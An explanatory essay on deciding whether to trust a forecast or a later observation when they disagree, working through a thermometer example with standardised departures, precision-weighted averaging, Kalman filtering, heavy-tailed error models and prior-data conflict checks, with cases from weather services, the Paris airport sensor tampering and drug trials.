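# When a forecast and a later observation disagree: which to trust

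## What it means for a forecast and an observation to conflict

A forecast and a later observation often disagree, and someone then has to decide which to trust. Weather services face this choice every few hours. Statistical offices, insurers, accountants, courts and, more recently, the people who measure what AI systems can do also face it. Several of these fields have developed rules for making it.

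On Monday evening, a forecaster predicts that the air temperature in a small town will be 20 °C at 3 p.m. on Tuesday. Her forecasts of this kind have an error spread of 2 °C, so about two in three are within 2 °C of the true temperature. At 3 p.m., a thermometer in the town reads 14 °C, and its error spread is only 1 °C. Given both numbers, we want to estimate the actual temperature.

Tuesday's thermometer reading of 14 °C is more trustworthy than Monday evening's forecast because its errors are smaller. Most people would choose the reading because it came later, and this is a good working rule, since errors are usually smaller when an estimate is made later and closer to the thing in question. The forecaster had to account for everything the atmosphere might do overnight, while the thermometer only had to be in contact with the air. But if the same thermometer had an error spread of 5 °C,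 the forecast would be the better guide, even though the reading came later.

### The terms

A *forecast* is a statement of what a quantity will be, or how likely an event is, made by someone who does not yet know the answer. An *observation* is a measurement or report of what happened, and it is often less direct than it looks. The World Meteorological Organization's *Guide to Meteorological Instruments and Methods of Observation* distinguishes a sample, which is a single instrument reading, from an observation, which comes from averaging or smoothing a series of samples. Two numbers from the same thermometer on the same afternoon can therefore differ without either being wrong.

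The *departure* is the observation minus the forecast of the same quantity, here 14 − 20 = −6 °C. Meteorologists also call it the "innovation", which *A Review of Innovation-Based Methods to Jointly Estimate Model and Observation Error* (2018) writes as y − H(x), where y is the observation, x is the forecast state of the atmosphere, and H converts that state into the quantity the instrument measures. For example, a weather model may hold one temperature for an area several kilometres wide, which H must convert into the temperature at the instrument's location before the subtraction is meaningful. A departure does not show whether the forecast or the observation is wrong, because even its average over many cases depends on the biases of both.

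The *error spread* is the standard deviation of a source's errors. (The "two in three" above holds if the errors follow the normal, bell-shaped curve.) The smaller the spread, the more weight the source should get. An estimate of the spread has to cover everything that can go wrong, and WMO warns against treating the uncertainty from a laboratory calibration as the total. With good practice, comparing a field thermometer against its standards leaves an uncertainty of about 0.1 °C, but the difference between a good and a bad shelter around the thermometer can reach 3 °C (half the departure in the invented case) or more.

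Both sources can also change after publication, and the name for the change depends on whether it fixes a mistake. An *amendment* is a new version of a standing forecast, issued because conditions or expectations have changed. A *correction* is a new version issued because the earlier one contained an error. If the forecaster sees the 14 °C and lowers her figure for five o'clock, she is making an amendment. She would issue a correction if she had meant 10 °C on Monday but typed 20. The US National Weather Service's *Terminal Aerodrome Forecasts* (2024), the instruction for its airport forecasts, makes this distinction. Typing errors, wrong times and bad formatting call for a correction, while an amendment depends on the forecaster's assessment of current and expected conditions. One new version can be both, since a forecaster who fixes a mistake is also supposed to update the rest of the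 forecast.

A *revision* is a later change to a published observation or statistic. Britain's Office for National Statistics lists late or fuller source data, new seasonal factors and better methods as typical causes. It defines a correction as an unplanned revision made after an error is discovered, so it treats corrections as one kind of revision. The *Revisions and Corrections Policy* (2026) from DCMS, the British government's culture department, distinguishes scheduled revisions from the correction of errors. Offices use these terms slightly differently, but a revised figure does not in itself mean that the office made a mistake.

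### When the later reading deserves less trust

A reading can be faulty. On 15 April 2026 the weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris recorded a late-afternoon high of 18.8 °C, and the temperature then began to fall. It then jumped from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes while the humidity plunged, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found no such spike at any other station in the area. The same station had recorded a similar jump nine days earlier. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the equipment and filed a complaint of tampering with the airport police. Amateurs on a weather forum suggested that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer,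 but Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, noted that nobody had confirmed the cause. Anyone who trusted a forecast maximum of 18 or 19 °C over the station's latest reading that evening would very probably have been right about the actual air temperature.

Other readings are sound but preliminary. A first estimate of a month's retail sales is based on the shops that have replied so far, and the statistical office expects to revise it. A forecast that missed the first estimate by a wide margin may turn out to be close to the revised one, so scoring the forecaster or rebuilding her model on the first estimate alone would be premature.

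A reading can also be accurate for its site but unrepresentative of the area the forecast covers. WMO defines representativeness as the degree to which an observation describes the value "needed for a specific purpose", and says it is not a fixed quality of the observation. Readings for large-scale weather maps should typically represent an area up to 100 km around the station, whereas a local application may need an area of 10 km or less. An unrepresentative site can cause much larger errors than the instrument does. Suppose the thermometer in the invented case stands in a shaded hollow by a stream. The air there may be at 14 °C, as measured, while the town as a whole is near 20 °C, as forecast.

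A forecast and an observation can also seem to conflict when they describe different things. Automated stations at many American airports report cloud only up to 12,000 feet, so a report of clear skies means clear below that height. The National Weather Service therefore tells forecasters who expect higher cloud to keep it in the forecast even when the station reports clear skies.

A forecast may have more evidence behind it than the word suggests. Weather centres estimate the present state of the atmosphere by data assimilation, which combines new observations with a short-range forecast from a few hours earlier. Both are uncertain, and *Background Error Covariance Iterative Updating with Invariant Observation Measures for Data Assimilation* (2019) describes the result as a compromise between them, with weights that depend on the size of each one's errors. For the January 2008 system at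 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Cardinali's *Adjoint diagnostics of data assimilation systems* put the contribution of the new observations at 7% and that of the short-range forecast at 93%. *Observation influence diagnostic of a data assimilation system* gives 18% and 82% for the centre's operational system.

The split varies with the system and the date, so neither pair of figures is a constant. They are also global averages, so one good thermometer does not necessarily get 7% of the weight at its own location. Still, the forecast had by far the larger share both times, because it contains information from earlier observations. Preferring the forecast to a single new reading therefore often means preferring thousands of older measurements, carried forward by the equations of the atmosphere, to one recent measurement.

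### Four questions inside the word "prevail"

People tend to give confident, contradictory answers when asked whether the forecast or the observation should prevail, and often they are answering different questions.

One question is what the true state is now. Suppose a driver fills her tank in the morning and expects the fuel gauge to show nearly full after half an hour of driving, but it drops to empty. The tank may be leaking or the gauge may be stuck, but the tank holds a definite amount of petrol, and she wants the best estimate of it from all she knows. That estimate doesn't depend on costs, promises or blame.

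Deciding what to do next is a separate question because it also depends on the consequences of being wrong. Suppose a hiker has read a forecast of thunderstorms from ten o'clock onwards, but at eleven the sky is clear. Her observation establishes the weather at eleven and shows that the forecast was wrong at least about the timing. She may still be wise to stay off the exposed ridge, since the storms could be late, lightning can kill her, and the lower path takes only an hour longer.

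A third question is what value settles a claim. Suppose visitors to a village fair guess the weight of a cake, and the organisers promise a prize for the guess nearest to the reading on their kitchen scale. That reading decides the winner even if it differs from the cake's true weight, so a butcher's scale showing 40 grams more would not change the result.

The Paris sensor shows the same thing. Polymarket, a website where traders bet on real-world outcomes, settled its contracts on the daily high in Paris using readings from the Charles de Gaulle airport station. NPR reported that one trader bet $119 on 15 April that 18 °C would not be the day's highest recorded temperature, and made a profit of $21,398. Those sums imply that other traders had put the chance of this at about 0.5%. Their price looks sensible as a forecast of the air temperature, but they lost because the contract depended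 on what the station recorded. Four days after the spike, Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city, but it did not reverse the payouts, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), which drew on the French broadcaster BFMTV. Pilots and controllers use the Charles de Gaulle readings for take-offs, landings and the choice of runway, and a reading that had settled a bet was no use to them if the air was five degrees cooler.

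The last question is whether the forecaster was at fault. Suppose a mechanic tells a customer in October that an old battery will probably last the winter, and it dies in January. Whether he did his job badly depends on what he tested and what he could have known at the time. If nine in ten batteries in that condition survive, he can give good advice and still turn out wrong one time in ten. The National Weather Service separates this question from the others. It scores its airport forecasts against what happened to find weaknesses, and promises never to use the scores against the forecasters. Its lawyers also advise that forecasters who exercise professional discretion are generally protected from liability.

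The four questions have different answers in the thermometer case. If both sources are sound, the best estimate of the air temperature lies between them and nearer to the thermometer, at about 15.2 °C (calculated in a later section). A gardener who had planned on a warm day and a mild night for the tomato seedlings on her terrace has good reason to bring them indoors even if she doubts the thermometer, because it takes ten minutes and she could otherwise lose the whole tray. An ice-cream seller whose insurance policy pays whenever this thermometer reads below 15 °C at three o'clock collects, even though the best estimate of the air temperature is above 15 °C. If the forecaster's errors follow the normal curve with the spread she claims, she should miss by 4.8 °C or more on about six days in a year of daily forecasts, so one such miss is no evidence of carelessness. She would have been careless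 if she had ignored a cold front on Monday's charts, even if Tuesday had happened to reach 20 °C.

On Wednesday a technician discovers that a lawn sprinkler had been soaking the thermometer since noon on Tuesday, so the best estimate of Tuesday's temperature moves back towards 20 °C. The discovery doesn't change the fact that the gardener's decision was a reasonable one to make on Tuesday afternoon. Whether the ice-cream seller keeps his money depends on whether his policy provides for faulty readings.

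The next three sections are still about the true state. They cover whether a departure is larger than chance would produce, how to weigh the two sources, and when to suspect the observation. Later sections cover amending a forecast, coping with missing data, the climate record, and then the settling of contracts, accounts and damages. Forecasts of AI progress and AI safety evaluations come near the end, so that they can be compared with the worked-out rules of older fields.

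## Checking that the disagreement is real

In many apparent conflicts, the forecast and the observation describe different things, or they differ by no more than ordinary errors would produce. The first step is to check that the two numbers are comparable, because otherwise there is no point in calculating how surprising the gap is.

### The same quantity, place, time and conditions

If the forecaster in the invented case had meant 20 °C as the day's maximum, a reading of 14 °C at three o'clock would not contradict her. Time zones can also create an apparent disagreement. A New York station that logs its readings in Universal Time will list the temperature at eleven on a summer morning under "15:00". Units and definitions need checking too, since a forecast of seasonally adjusted unemployment can differ from an unadjusted figure without contradicting it.

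Matching the place is harder, because a weather model's temperature stands for a whole area and a thermometer measures at one point. Even if both were perfect, they would differ. Janjić, Bormann and colleagues (2018), in *On the representation error in data assimilation*, call this difference representation error (other meteorologists say "representativeness error") and separate it from measurement error, which comes from the instrument alone. In their example, a perfect barometer at the centre of a strong tropical cyclone will typically read much lower than the model's forecast, because the model cannot represent everything that happens at that scale. Their definition of representation error also includes errors in converting the model's quantities into what the instrument measures, and errors from the way a weather centre processes and screens its observations.

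For temperature, we can put numbers on the difference between a point and an area. ECMWF's *Accounting for representativeness in the verification of ensemble forecasts* (2020), a memorandum by Zied Ben Bouallègue of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, compared single stations in a dense European network with the average of the stations in the square around them. The squares ranged from 20 to 150 km across. The method first corrects the forecast for height, by 0.0065 °C for every metre between the station and the model's ground level. For squares less than 100 km across, the remaining scatter of a station around the area's temperature has a standard deviation of about

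0.02*A* + (0.35 − 0.002*A*) × *D*^¼ °C,

where *A* is the width of the square in kilometres and *D* is the height difference in metres. On flat ground this gives 1.6 °C for the 80 km grid that the centre used for its ensemble forecasts (sets of parallel forecasts) until 2006, and about 0.4 °C for the 18 km grid it was using in 2020. Hills add a good deal. A station 200 m above the model's ground in a 20 km square has a scatter of 1.6 °C even after the height correction. The formula is approximate, partly because some of the area averages came from only five stations. ECMWF adds random noise of this size to its forecasts before scoring them against stations, since anyone who ignores the mismatch may rank competing forecasting systems in the wrong order.

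The best instrument can also depend on whether the question concerns a point or an area. Goeber, of Britain's Met Office, describes a rainfall campaign that put 49 gauges in an English river catchment of 135 square kilometres, about the size of a typical grid box in a regional model of the time. For rain at a point, the radar's errors were about twice those of a single gauge. For the average over the whole catchment, the radar did best in all but the heaviest rain. Someone checking a model's rainfall against the nearest gauge might therefore be using an instrument that is more accurate at a point to check an average over an area.

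A forecast and an observation also don't disagree if the forecast depended on a condition that wasn't met. Suppose a builder says in January that a house will be ready by June if the council grants a permit by the end of February. The council grants it in April, and in June the house has no roof. The forecast covered only the case in which the permit came on time, so the missing roof neither confirms nor refutes it. But a condition excuses a forecast only if the forecaster stated it beforehand. Something always turns out differently from what the forecaster expected, so an unmet condition is easy to find afterwards.

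A forecast can also change the outcome when people act on it. In July 2011 the authorities in Los Angeles closed part of Interstate 405, one of the busiest motorways in America, for a weekend to demolish part of a bridge. Officials had warned of enormous traffic jams, and so many drivers stayed at home that traffic was unusually light. The warning was wrong about that weekend's traffic, but the light traffic did not test the belief behind it, that the city would jam if people drove as usual.

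A forecaster who says that a warning prevented the harm should be able to show that people changed what they did. Otherwise every false alarm could pass as a success. A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money and the bank then fails. The failure is little evidence of whether the bank was sound before the rumour.

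### How large a gap ordinary errors produce

Once the numbers are comparable, we can ask whether the gap is too large for the errors that each source usually makes. The thermometer reading is the true temperature plus the thermometer's error, and the forecast is the true temperature plus the forecaster's error. Subtracting one from the other removes the true temperature, so the departure consists only of the two errors. If these are independent, their variances (the squares of the error spreads) add up. The *standardised departure* is the size of the gap divided by the square root of that sum:

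6 ÷ √(2² + 1²) = 6 ÷ √5 = 2.68.

If neither source is faulty and their errors are normal and average zero, a gap at least this large would occur about 0.7% of the time, or on one day in 137. That is rare enough to justify looking for a fault. A weather service that compares a thousand stations with its forecast every day would see about seven such gaps daily by chance alone, so a single one is less remarkable there. Weather centres base rejection limits on ratios of this kind, as a later section explains. Dividing the gap by the thermometer's spread alone would wrongly give 6, making an unusual afternoon look practically impossible.

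The answer is sensitive to the assumptions used. The table starts from the same forecast and reading and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Combined spread (°C) | Standardised departure | Chance of a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 2.24 | 2.68 | 0.7% |
| The forecaster's error spread is really 3 °C | 3.16 | 1.90 | 6% |
| The forecast is for a 20 km square, and the station stands 200 m above the model's ground | 2.73 | 1.72 | 9% |
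| The two errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 1.73 | 3.46 | 0.05% |
| The combined error is heavy-tailed (Student's *t*, 3 degrees of freedom) | 2.24 | 2.68 | 1.9% |

In the third row, the height correction lowers the forecast from 20 °C to 18.7 °C, leaving a gap of 4.7 °C. The sum includes the local scatter of 1.6 °C along with the two error spreads, which is right only if neither spread already included that scatter. In both the second and third rows, the apparent conflict becomes a fairly ordinary disagreement, although nobody has shown that the forecast or the thermometer was faulty.

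In the fourth row, the two errors are no longer independent. Suppose the forecaster adjusts her forecasts using this thermometer's recent readings, and the thermometer has been drifting. Part of its error then appears in both the forecast and the new reading, and cancels in the subtraction. The variance of the departure becomes the sum of the two variances minus 2*ρ* times the product of the two spreads, where *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. With *ρ* = 0.5, the variance falls from 5 to 3, so the same six-degree gap is more surprising.

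Shared error does more harm when the sources agree, because both can be wrong by the same amount, so there is no difference between them. Janjić and colleagues treat the observations and the model as independent sources of information as long as the processing of the observations doesn't depend on the model, but screening often does. If a centre throws out readings far from its forecast, the remaining readings will agree with the forecast partly because of how the centre chose them.

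### When the forecast was a probability

A forecaster who says that rain is 90% likely can be right about the odds and still see a dry day. The dry day does count against her forecast, and a *likelihood ratio* measures how much by dividing the probability of what happened under one account by its probability under another. A dry day had a 10% chance if her forecast was right and a 50% chance if the real chance of rain was only 50%, so it counts 5 to 1 against the 90% forecast relative to the 50% one.

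How much we should trust a forecaster after a miss depends on how much we trusted her before. Suppose her record had persuaded us, at odds of 9 to 1, that her 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time rather than only half the time, like coin flips. After the miss, the odds are 9 to 5 in her favour. Each hit counts 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8 to 1, for her, so three hits slightly more than make up for one miss. A miss counts more against a more confident forecast. On the same comparison, it counts 50 to 1 against a 99% forecast, and a single genuine miss refutes a forecast of 100%.

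These ratios all hold only if the outcome was recorded correctly. If one outcome in twenty is recorded the wrong way round, a recorded miss counts only about 3.6 to 1 against the 90% forecast. The ratio for the 99% forecast drops from 50 to about 8.5, because a recording error is now a more likely explanation for the miss than the 1% event. Checking a reported miss is therefore more useful when the forecast was more confident.

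A run of forecasts is a better test than a single one. If a forecaster makes ten independent forecasts at 90% and her probabilities are right, she will score nine hits on average, but she will get eight or fewer about 26% of the time, seven or fewer about 7% of the time, and six or fewer about 1.3% of the time. Exactly six hits is also about 18 times as likely if the true probabilities were 50% as it is if they were 90%. A forecaster with that record should probably have given probabilities lower than 90%.

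If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain for each of ten neighbouring towns on the same afternoon, the results test her much less than ten independent forecasts would. If a single weather front decides all ten, she has in effect made one forecast, and the chance that she misses all of them is about 10%. The choice of run matters too, because a critic who searches hundreds of forecasts for the worst ten in a row will find a bad stretch in almost anyone's record.

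### Formal checks for conflict

Statisticians have extended the standardised departure into more general tests. In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* is a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before new data arrive, and a forecast with an error spread can serve as one. A *data model* describes how likely different data would be for each possible value of the unknown. Bayes' theorem combines the two into a *posterior*, the distribution for the unknown after the data arrive.

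Bayes' theorem gives a posterior even when the prior and the measurement conflict badly. In an example from Andrew Gelman's *It's not "prior-data conflict"*, the prior is centred on 0 and the measurement is 10, each with a spread of 1. The posterior is centred on 5 with a spread of 0.7, and nothing in the calculation indicates a conflict. Yet 5 is five of the original spreads away from both 0 and 10, so the posterior is concentrated around a value that neither the prior nor the measurement supports.

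George Box proposed checking a model against the data before using it for estimation. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), he divided scientific learning into criticism and estimation, and used a different part of the model for each. The predictive part gives the distribution of data expected from the prior and the data model together, and we criticise the model by asking how unusual the actual data are under that distribution. We use the posterior part for estimation. In *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (1980), Bailey and Box recommended using the posterior only if the predictive check has failed to discredit the model. Box (1982) thought that Bayes' theorem completely solved the problem of estimation but could not do the essential part of criticism, which needs an argument about how often such data would occur.

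Box's check tests the prior and the data model together, so a bad result might come from either. In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) proposed checking them separately, starting with the data model. If no value of the unknown could plausibly have produced the data, comparing those data with the prior makes no sense. If the data model passes, the analyst reduces the data to a summary that keeps all their information about the unknown, such as the average of several readings. The analyst then calculates how likely the prior made a summary at least as improbable as the one observed. For normal errors this gives the standardised departure again. With a prior of 20 ± 2 °C and one reading with a spread of 1 °C, the formula gives the 0.7% calculated above.

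The check also works for counts. In one of their examples, the prior puts a success rate at around 20%, with about as much confidence as 5 successes and 20 failures would give. Nine successes in ten trials then have a p-value (the chance of a result at least this improbable) of about 0.0001, which indicates a conflict. One success in ten has a p-value of 0.74, which does not. If the prior had treated every success rate as equally likely, no count could have conflicted with it. Similarly, a forecast of 20 °C with an error spread of 20 °C would conflict with almost no reading, but it would be of little use.

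Evans and Moshonov's check can give different results depending on how someone collected the data. For example, two prospectors might both start out thinking every success rate equally likely. One plans to drill twenty wells and finds oil in one of them. The other drills until the first strike, which comes at the twentieth well. Both reach the same posterior for the success rate, but the check gives the first a p-value of 1 and the second a p-value of 0.05. Evans and Moshonov attribute the difference to the second prospector's prior, which they say was not quite sensible because it gave weight to success rates close to zero, at which the drilling might never have ended.

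More data make the check more precise but not conclusive. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) reports that, as data accumulate, the p-value converges to the prior probability of values no more plausible than the true one. If the thermometer were perfect and still read 14 °C, the p-value would be about 0.3%, because a forecaster with an error spread of 2 °C is occasionally off by six degrees. The paper also explains that the check is worth doing because, when prior and data conflict, even the Bayesian conclusions least sensitive to the prior depend on which prior the analyst chose. Enough data can overwhelm the prior, as Evans and Moshonov point out, so a real conflict may make no practical difference.

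Medical researchers use these checks when they carry results from earlier trials into a new one. *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for these checks, gives an example. The trial's planners decide in advance to reconsider the prior if the p-value is below 0.05, so that they can't choose a threshold to suit the result. Partway through the trial, 18 of 40 patients have responded. The p-value is 0.502, which makes the result about as surprising as a coin landing heads, so they keep the prior.

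The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a non-binding draft from the American drug regulator, shows that comparability comes first in drug trials too. In two applications to treat children with type 2 diabetes, the companies borrowed results from adults. The reviewers noted that the disease progresses differently in children, but judged the underlying biology similar enough to justify this. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reports that the draft also recommends guarding against conflict between the older and new results, for example by giving the older results less weight or showing how the conclusion changes under other priors.

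### What the gap cannot tell us

Gelman thinks the usual name for these checks is misleading. In his view, data can conflict with a prior only through a model of how the data arose, and the prior also depends on a model, which connects past experience to the present case.

Gelman's example is the "Mississippi miracle", a sharp rise in fourth-grade reading scores after the state changed its education policy, at a time when national scores were flat and then falling. There is reason for doubt because many dramatic school improvements in the past turned out to be artefacts of selection or manipulated data. We can use that history against Mississippi only if we treat its policy as a typical draw from the population of school reforms. If we instead take the scores as evidence that the policy worked, we assume that they measure reading without bias and would have stayed roughly level without the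 policy. People argued, for instance, about how many pupils had repeated third grade or an earlier grade, since that affects which children sit the fourth-grade test. Gelman does not try to settle the dispute, but he identifies the two sets of assumptions that need checking.

The thermometer case also depends on assumptions of this kind. A reading of 14 °C contradicts a forecast of 20 °C for the town only if the thermometer was dry, shaded and in air typical of the town. The lawn sprinkler discovered on Wednesday had wet the thermometer, so the reading did not contradict the forecast.

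We can't use these tests to determine which side is wrong, because the standardised departure has the same size if we swap the forecast and the reading. A value of 2.68 could come from a bad forecast, a bad thermometer, error spreads that were set too small, or chance alone. The 0.7% is not the probability that both sources are sound, which also depends on how often forecasts and thermometers fail.

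The scatter among several readings can test the instruments without using the forecast. Suppose five thermometers, each with an error spread of 1 °C, read 12.8, 13.6, 13.6, 14.9 and 15.1 °C. They average 14 °C and differ by about as much as they should. If they had read 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20 °C, the average would be the same, but we would know that something was wrong with the instruments or with the spread we had assumed for them. Agreement is less informative if all five thermometers stand in the same shaded hollow, because they would agree and still give the wrong temperature for the town.

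## Weighing the two sources by their reliability

If the checks find no mismatch and no sign of a fault, both the forecast and the reading carry information about the temperature, and discarding either would lose some of it. The usual solution is to average them, giving more weight to the source with the smaller errors.

### The precision-weighted average

Let *w* be the thermometer's share of the weight, so that the estimate is *w* × 14 + (1 − *w*) × 20. The error of the estimate is the same mixture of the thermometer's error and the forecaster's. If those errors are independent and average zero, the variance of the mixture is

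*w*² × 1² + (1 − *w*)² × 2² = 5*w*² − 8*w* + 4.

This is smallest at *w* = 0.8, where it equals 0.8. The best estimate is therefore

0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 20 = 15.2 °C,

with an error spread of √0.8, or 0.89 °C. That is slightly better than the thermometer's own 1 °C, so even the weaker source helped a little.

In general, each source's weight is proportional to its *precision*, which is 1 divided by its variance. The thermometer has a precision of 1 and the forecast 0.25, so the thermometer gets four times the weight. In an example from an ECMWF user guide, reports of 10 °C and 15 °C, with errors of 2 and 3 degrees respectively, combine in the same way to give 11.5 °C.

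The weights depend on accurate estimates of the error spreads. If the forecaster's spread is actually 3 °C, the thermometer should get 0.9 of the weight and the estimate falls to 14.6 °C. Shared errors matter more. With the original spreads and a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the best weight for the thermometer is 1, and the forecast adds nothing. Averaging the two anyway would count some of the same evidence twice.

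The *Kalman filter* repeats this average each time a new measurement arrives. The lecture slides *Statistical Data Assimilation* write it as the forecast plus a weight, which engineers call the *gain*, times the departure. Here that is 20 + 0.8 × (−6) = 15.2. The filter then turns the 15.2 °C into a forecast for four o'clock and increases the variance, because predictions of the next hour are imperfect. If an hour adds 0.7, the variance of the new forecast is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, and the four o'clock reading gets a weight of 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6. After a few more hourly readings, the weight settles near 0.56.

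If the designer assumes that the hourly forecasts add no error, the weight on the thermometer reading falls from 0.8 to 0.44, then 0.31, and so on towards zero. The filter eventually makes almost no use of the thermometer, however far the real temperature has moved.

### A compromise that both sources reject

The spread of 0.89 °C depends only on the two error spreads, so it would have been the same if the thermometer had read 19.9 °C. As in Gelman's example, the size of the disagreement does not affect the spread.

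That is tolerable for a gap of six degrees. If the thermometer instead reads 0 °C, the formula gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 4 °C, still with a spread of 0.89 °C. This estimate differs from the reading by 4 times the thermometer's error spread and from the forecast by 8 times the forecaster's, so it fits neither source.

The derivation did not assume normal errors, so 0.8 gives the smallest average squared error of any fixed weight whenever the errors are independent and have these spreads. But a fixed weight applies every day, including the rare day when one source has failed completely. If both errors are normal, no other rule has a smaller average squared error, but a gap of 20 °C should then occur less than once in a billion billion days. When such a gap does occur, it is much more sensible to doubt that the errors are normal than to accept the 4 °C.

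### Allowing one source to be badly wrong

The remedy is to give a heavy-tailed error distribution to the source more likely to be grossly wrong. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) reviewed fifty years of work on this idea in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. They found that these models typically favour one source and reject the other, wholly or partly, as the conflict becomes more extreme. Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, traces the strategy to Bruno de Finetti in 1961. Dawid (1973) and O'Hagan (1979), among others, later developed the formal theory.

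A common choice is *Student's t* distribution, which resembles the normal curve in the middle but has heavier tails. Its *scale* sets the width of the middle, and its *degrees of freedom* set the weight of the tails, with fewer degrees meaning heavier tails. With 3 degrees of freedom, about 15 errors in 1,000 exceed five times the scale, whereas under the normal curve fewer than one in a million exceed five times the error spread.

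To see why this changes the answer, think of each source as pulling the estimate towards itself. (The pull is the slope of the logarithm of the probability, and the most probable temperature is where the two pulls balance.) For a normal error with spread *s*, the pull at a distance *r* is *r*/*s*². It grows without limit, which is why the 0 °C reading dragged the average so far. For a Student *t* error with 3 degrees of freedom and scale *s*, the pull is

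4*r* ÷ (3*s*² + *r*²).

This grows at first, peaks at about 1.7 times the scale, and then fades. A reading far from everything else therefore has less influence than a reading only moderately far away. (The Huber distribution, which weather centres use and the next section describes, holds the pull constant at large distances instead of letting it fade.)

Suppose first that the forecast is the heavy-tailed source, with a scale of 2 °C, and the thermometer's error is normal with a spread of 1 °C. For a reading of 0 °C, the pulls balance where

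*T* = 4(20 − *T*) ÷ (12 + (20 − *T*)²),

which gives *T* = 0.2 °C. The forecast has almost no influence, and the spread of the estimate is about 1.0 °C, as if the thermometer were the only source.

Now make the thermometer the heavy-tailed source, with a scale of 1 °C, and the forecaster's error normal with a spread of 2 °C. The balance becomes

(20 − *T*) ÷ 4 = 4*T* ÷ (3 + *T*²),

which gives *T* = 19.2 °C, with a spread of about 2 °C. The forecast and the reading are the same as before, and so are their scales. All that has changed is which of them we thought capable of a gross error, and the estimate has moved by 19 °C.

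The table gives the most probable temperature for other readings, with the forecast always at 20 °C.

| Thermometer reads (°C) | Both errors normal | Heavy-tailed forecast | Heavy-tailed thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17.6 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 14 | 15.2 | 14.5 | 15.5 |
| 12 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 18.1 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 19.2 |

At a reading of 17 °C, the assumptions make almost no difference to the estimate. In the last column, the estimate falls as the reading drops from 17 °C to 14 °C, then rises as the reading drops further. It rises because a reading of 10 °C on a day forecast at 20 °C is better evidence of a broken thermometer than of a cold afternoon.

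When the two sources disagree moderately, nobody can tell whether the surprising one has failed. If a thermometer with heavy-tailed errors reads 12 °C, the spread of the estimate is about 2.4 °C, larger than the forecaster's 2 °C, so the reading has made us less certain than we were before. If it reads 14 °C, the probabilities are lopsided. The most probable temperature is 15.5 °C but the average is 16.7 °C, so someone who needs a single number has to choose between them.

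We could also give heavy tails to both sources. For the reading of 0 °C, the result has two humps, with about 87% of the probability nearer to the thermometer's reading and 13% nearer to the forecast. The thermometer's share is larger only because the gap is 10 times the forecast's scale and 20 times the thermometer's, so an error that large would be less surprising in the forecast. Two humps are awkward to report, but they represent the disagreement more accurately than 4 ± 0.89 °C does.

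### Making the choice before the conflict

The same numbers can give 0.2 °C or 19.2 °C depending on which source is assumed to have heavy-tailed errors, so an analyst who makes that assumption after seeing the conflict can largely choose her answer. She should decide beforehand, using each source's record of gross errors. The spread of a source's errors is not enough, because a thermometer can be accurate on 999 days and wildly wrong on the thousandth.

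If a one-day temperature forecast and a thermometer differ by 20 °C, the record of past errors would usually suggest that the thermometer is wrong. Forecast errors that large are very rare in most climates, while sprinklers, loose wires and hairdryers can all produce an absurd reading. For the cost of a new roof, the record would often suggest that the forecast is wrong, because architects' estimates sometimes turn out to be half the final cost, but a builder's invoice rarely has the wrong number of digits. A record can also show that the assumed error distribution has tails that are too heavy. If a thermometer has never been off by more than 5 °C in 1,000 checked readings, a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1 °C is too pessimistic, since we'd have expected about 15 such errors.

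Engineers who track moving objects choose an error distribution for each sensor separately. The filter in *Fixed-structure Gaussian Mixture Filtering with Robust Measurement Updates under Outliers* (2026) assumes Student *t* errors for measurement channels prone to outliers (readings with unusually large errors) and normal errors for the rest.

In drug trials that borrow earlier results, those results play the part of the forecast. A *robust mixture prior* combines a distribution based on them with a much vaguer one and gives each a weight. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets a weight of 0.2 on the vague part as allowing for a 20% chance that old and new results conflict, and notes that researchers can discuss this weight while planning the study. Once the new data arrive, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds between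 the two parts by the ratio of the probabilities they gave those data.

For the forecast of 20 °C, this might mean giving a weight of 80% to the usual spread of 2 °C and 20% to a wide spread of 20 °C with the same centre. The odds in favour of the usual spread start at 4 to 1. A reading of 14 °C lowers them to about even, and the estimate becomes 14.6 °C. A reading of 0 °C lowers them almost to zero.

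We have to choose the width of the vague part as carefully as its weight. If we set its spread to 2,000 °C to express total ignorance, the reading of 14 °C raises the odds on the usual forecast from 4 to 1 to about 98 to 1. The vague part spreads its probability over so many absurd temperatures that it gives 14 °C even less than the usual forecast does, which itself predicted the reading poorly. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox.

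In *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025), Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues examined the problem in a hypothetical trial with 150 treated patients, 50 control patients and earlier data equivalent to another 100 controls. When the vague part of the prior had a variance of 10¹⁰⁰, the analysis gave the old data full weight however badly they conflicted with the new. As the true control result increased above the historical one, the chance of wrongly declaring the treatment effective rose from nearly 0 to 1.

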